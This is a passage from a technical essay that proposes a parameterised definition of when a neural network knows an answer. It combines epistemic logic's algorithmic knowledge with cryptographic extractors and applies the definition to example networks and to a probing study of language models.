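Bellare and Goldreich can reply that their definition covers only knowledge that an interaction demonstrates, so it implies nothing about a network without the phrase in its prompt. The definition is then consistent, but a failed extraction is no evidence of ignorance. X treats the phrase as part of the data, so it gives the natural verdict that the network knows the factor when the phrase is in its prompt and not otherwise.

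### A definition with its parameters stated

Pucella wrote in 2013 that the relationship between the computational approach to confidentiality and classical epistemic logic was "essentially unexplored". But Halpern, Pass and Raman had stated in 2009 that a variant of their formula for zero knowledge characterises proofs of knowledge. This link suggests that one definition can include both the algorithmic knowledge operator X and cryptographic extractors.

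Fischer and Zuck's definition comes closest to cryptographic extraction. In its randomised version, an agent knows a value with confidence α relative to a knowledge generator M if M returns something other than "?" with probability at least α. An extractor that outputs a witness or reports failure is such a generator, with α = p − κ. Fischer and Zuck also allow programs that make mistakes, and call the result belief. Their example is an instrument that detects underground oil and is right in 90 per cent of places.

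The following definition is an inference from these results, and none of the works it draws on states it. It adds a budget and a comparison without the network, which the third network and the easy number 8051 showed to be necessary. We have to choose:

- a collection of questions with a probability distribution, and a relation R that determines which answers to each question are right;
- the kind of access to the network, which may be to its answers, to its token probabilities (as in Hongler and colleagues' implicit knowledge) or to its activations;
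- a reader E, fixed before anyone draws the questions, which returns an answer or "?";
- a budget b, so that if the network takes t steps on a question, E and its runs of the network take at most bt steps in total;
- a success rate α and an error rate β;
- a margin γ.

Relative to those choices, the network knows the answers to these questions if three conditions hold. First, E stays within the budget. Second, E gives a right answer with probability at least α and a wrong one with probability at most β. Third, no reader of the same kind and budget, but without the network, gives a right answer with probability above α − γ. The network knows the answer to one particular question if these conditions hold and E gives a right answer to that question.

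X results if E is the network's own way of answering, b is 1, and α, β and γ are unconstrained. If a program can check R, E can replace its wrong answers with "?", so β is zero, as for a cryptographic extractor. The standard extractor has a polynomial budget and must succeed on every statement, not just on average, while the precise extractor has a b of about 2. K results, again without a margin, if E may be any function of the local state, however hard to compute, and must always be right.

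The network that always answers "Yes" now fails because a constant program without the network does equally well. A network that reads 8051 and leaves the division to a probe also fails. The network with the large probe knows the factor if b is at least 13.5, since the run and the probe together take 108 billion steps. The network with the small probes knows it even if b is barely above 1.

In the study of hidden knowledge in three language models, greedy decoding has b = 1 and α = 0.212. Using a probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raises α to 0.237 but also raises b to about 1,000. Neither reader ever returns "?", so β = 1 − α for both. Finding γ would require training a probe on the questions and candidate answers without the network's activations.

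The definition gives a statement that is true or false at each point of a system, so a logician can put it inside the knowledge operator K, as Halpern, Pass and Raman do with their operator for generating witnesses. "The evaluator knows that the network knows the factor" is then well defined, even though the whole sentence has no witness. The extractor definition alone could not express this kind of knowledge about knowledge.

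The definition doesn't specify which access and budget to choose. Fischer and Zuck treat this as a strength, since each M gives its own degree of knowledge, but two people can disagree about whether a network knows something only because one allows a larger budget. Showing that a network doesn't know something also requires ruling out every reader with the chosen access and budget. For the network with the encrypted factor, standard assumptions about ciphers and factoring rule them out, but nobody has a comparable argument for what an ordinary language model has learned about the world.
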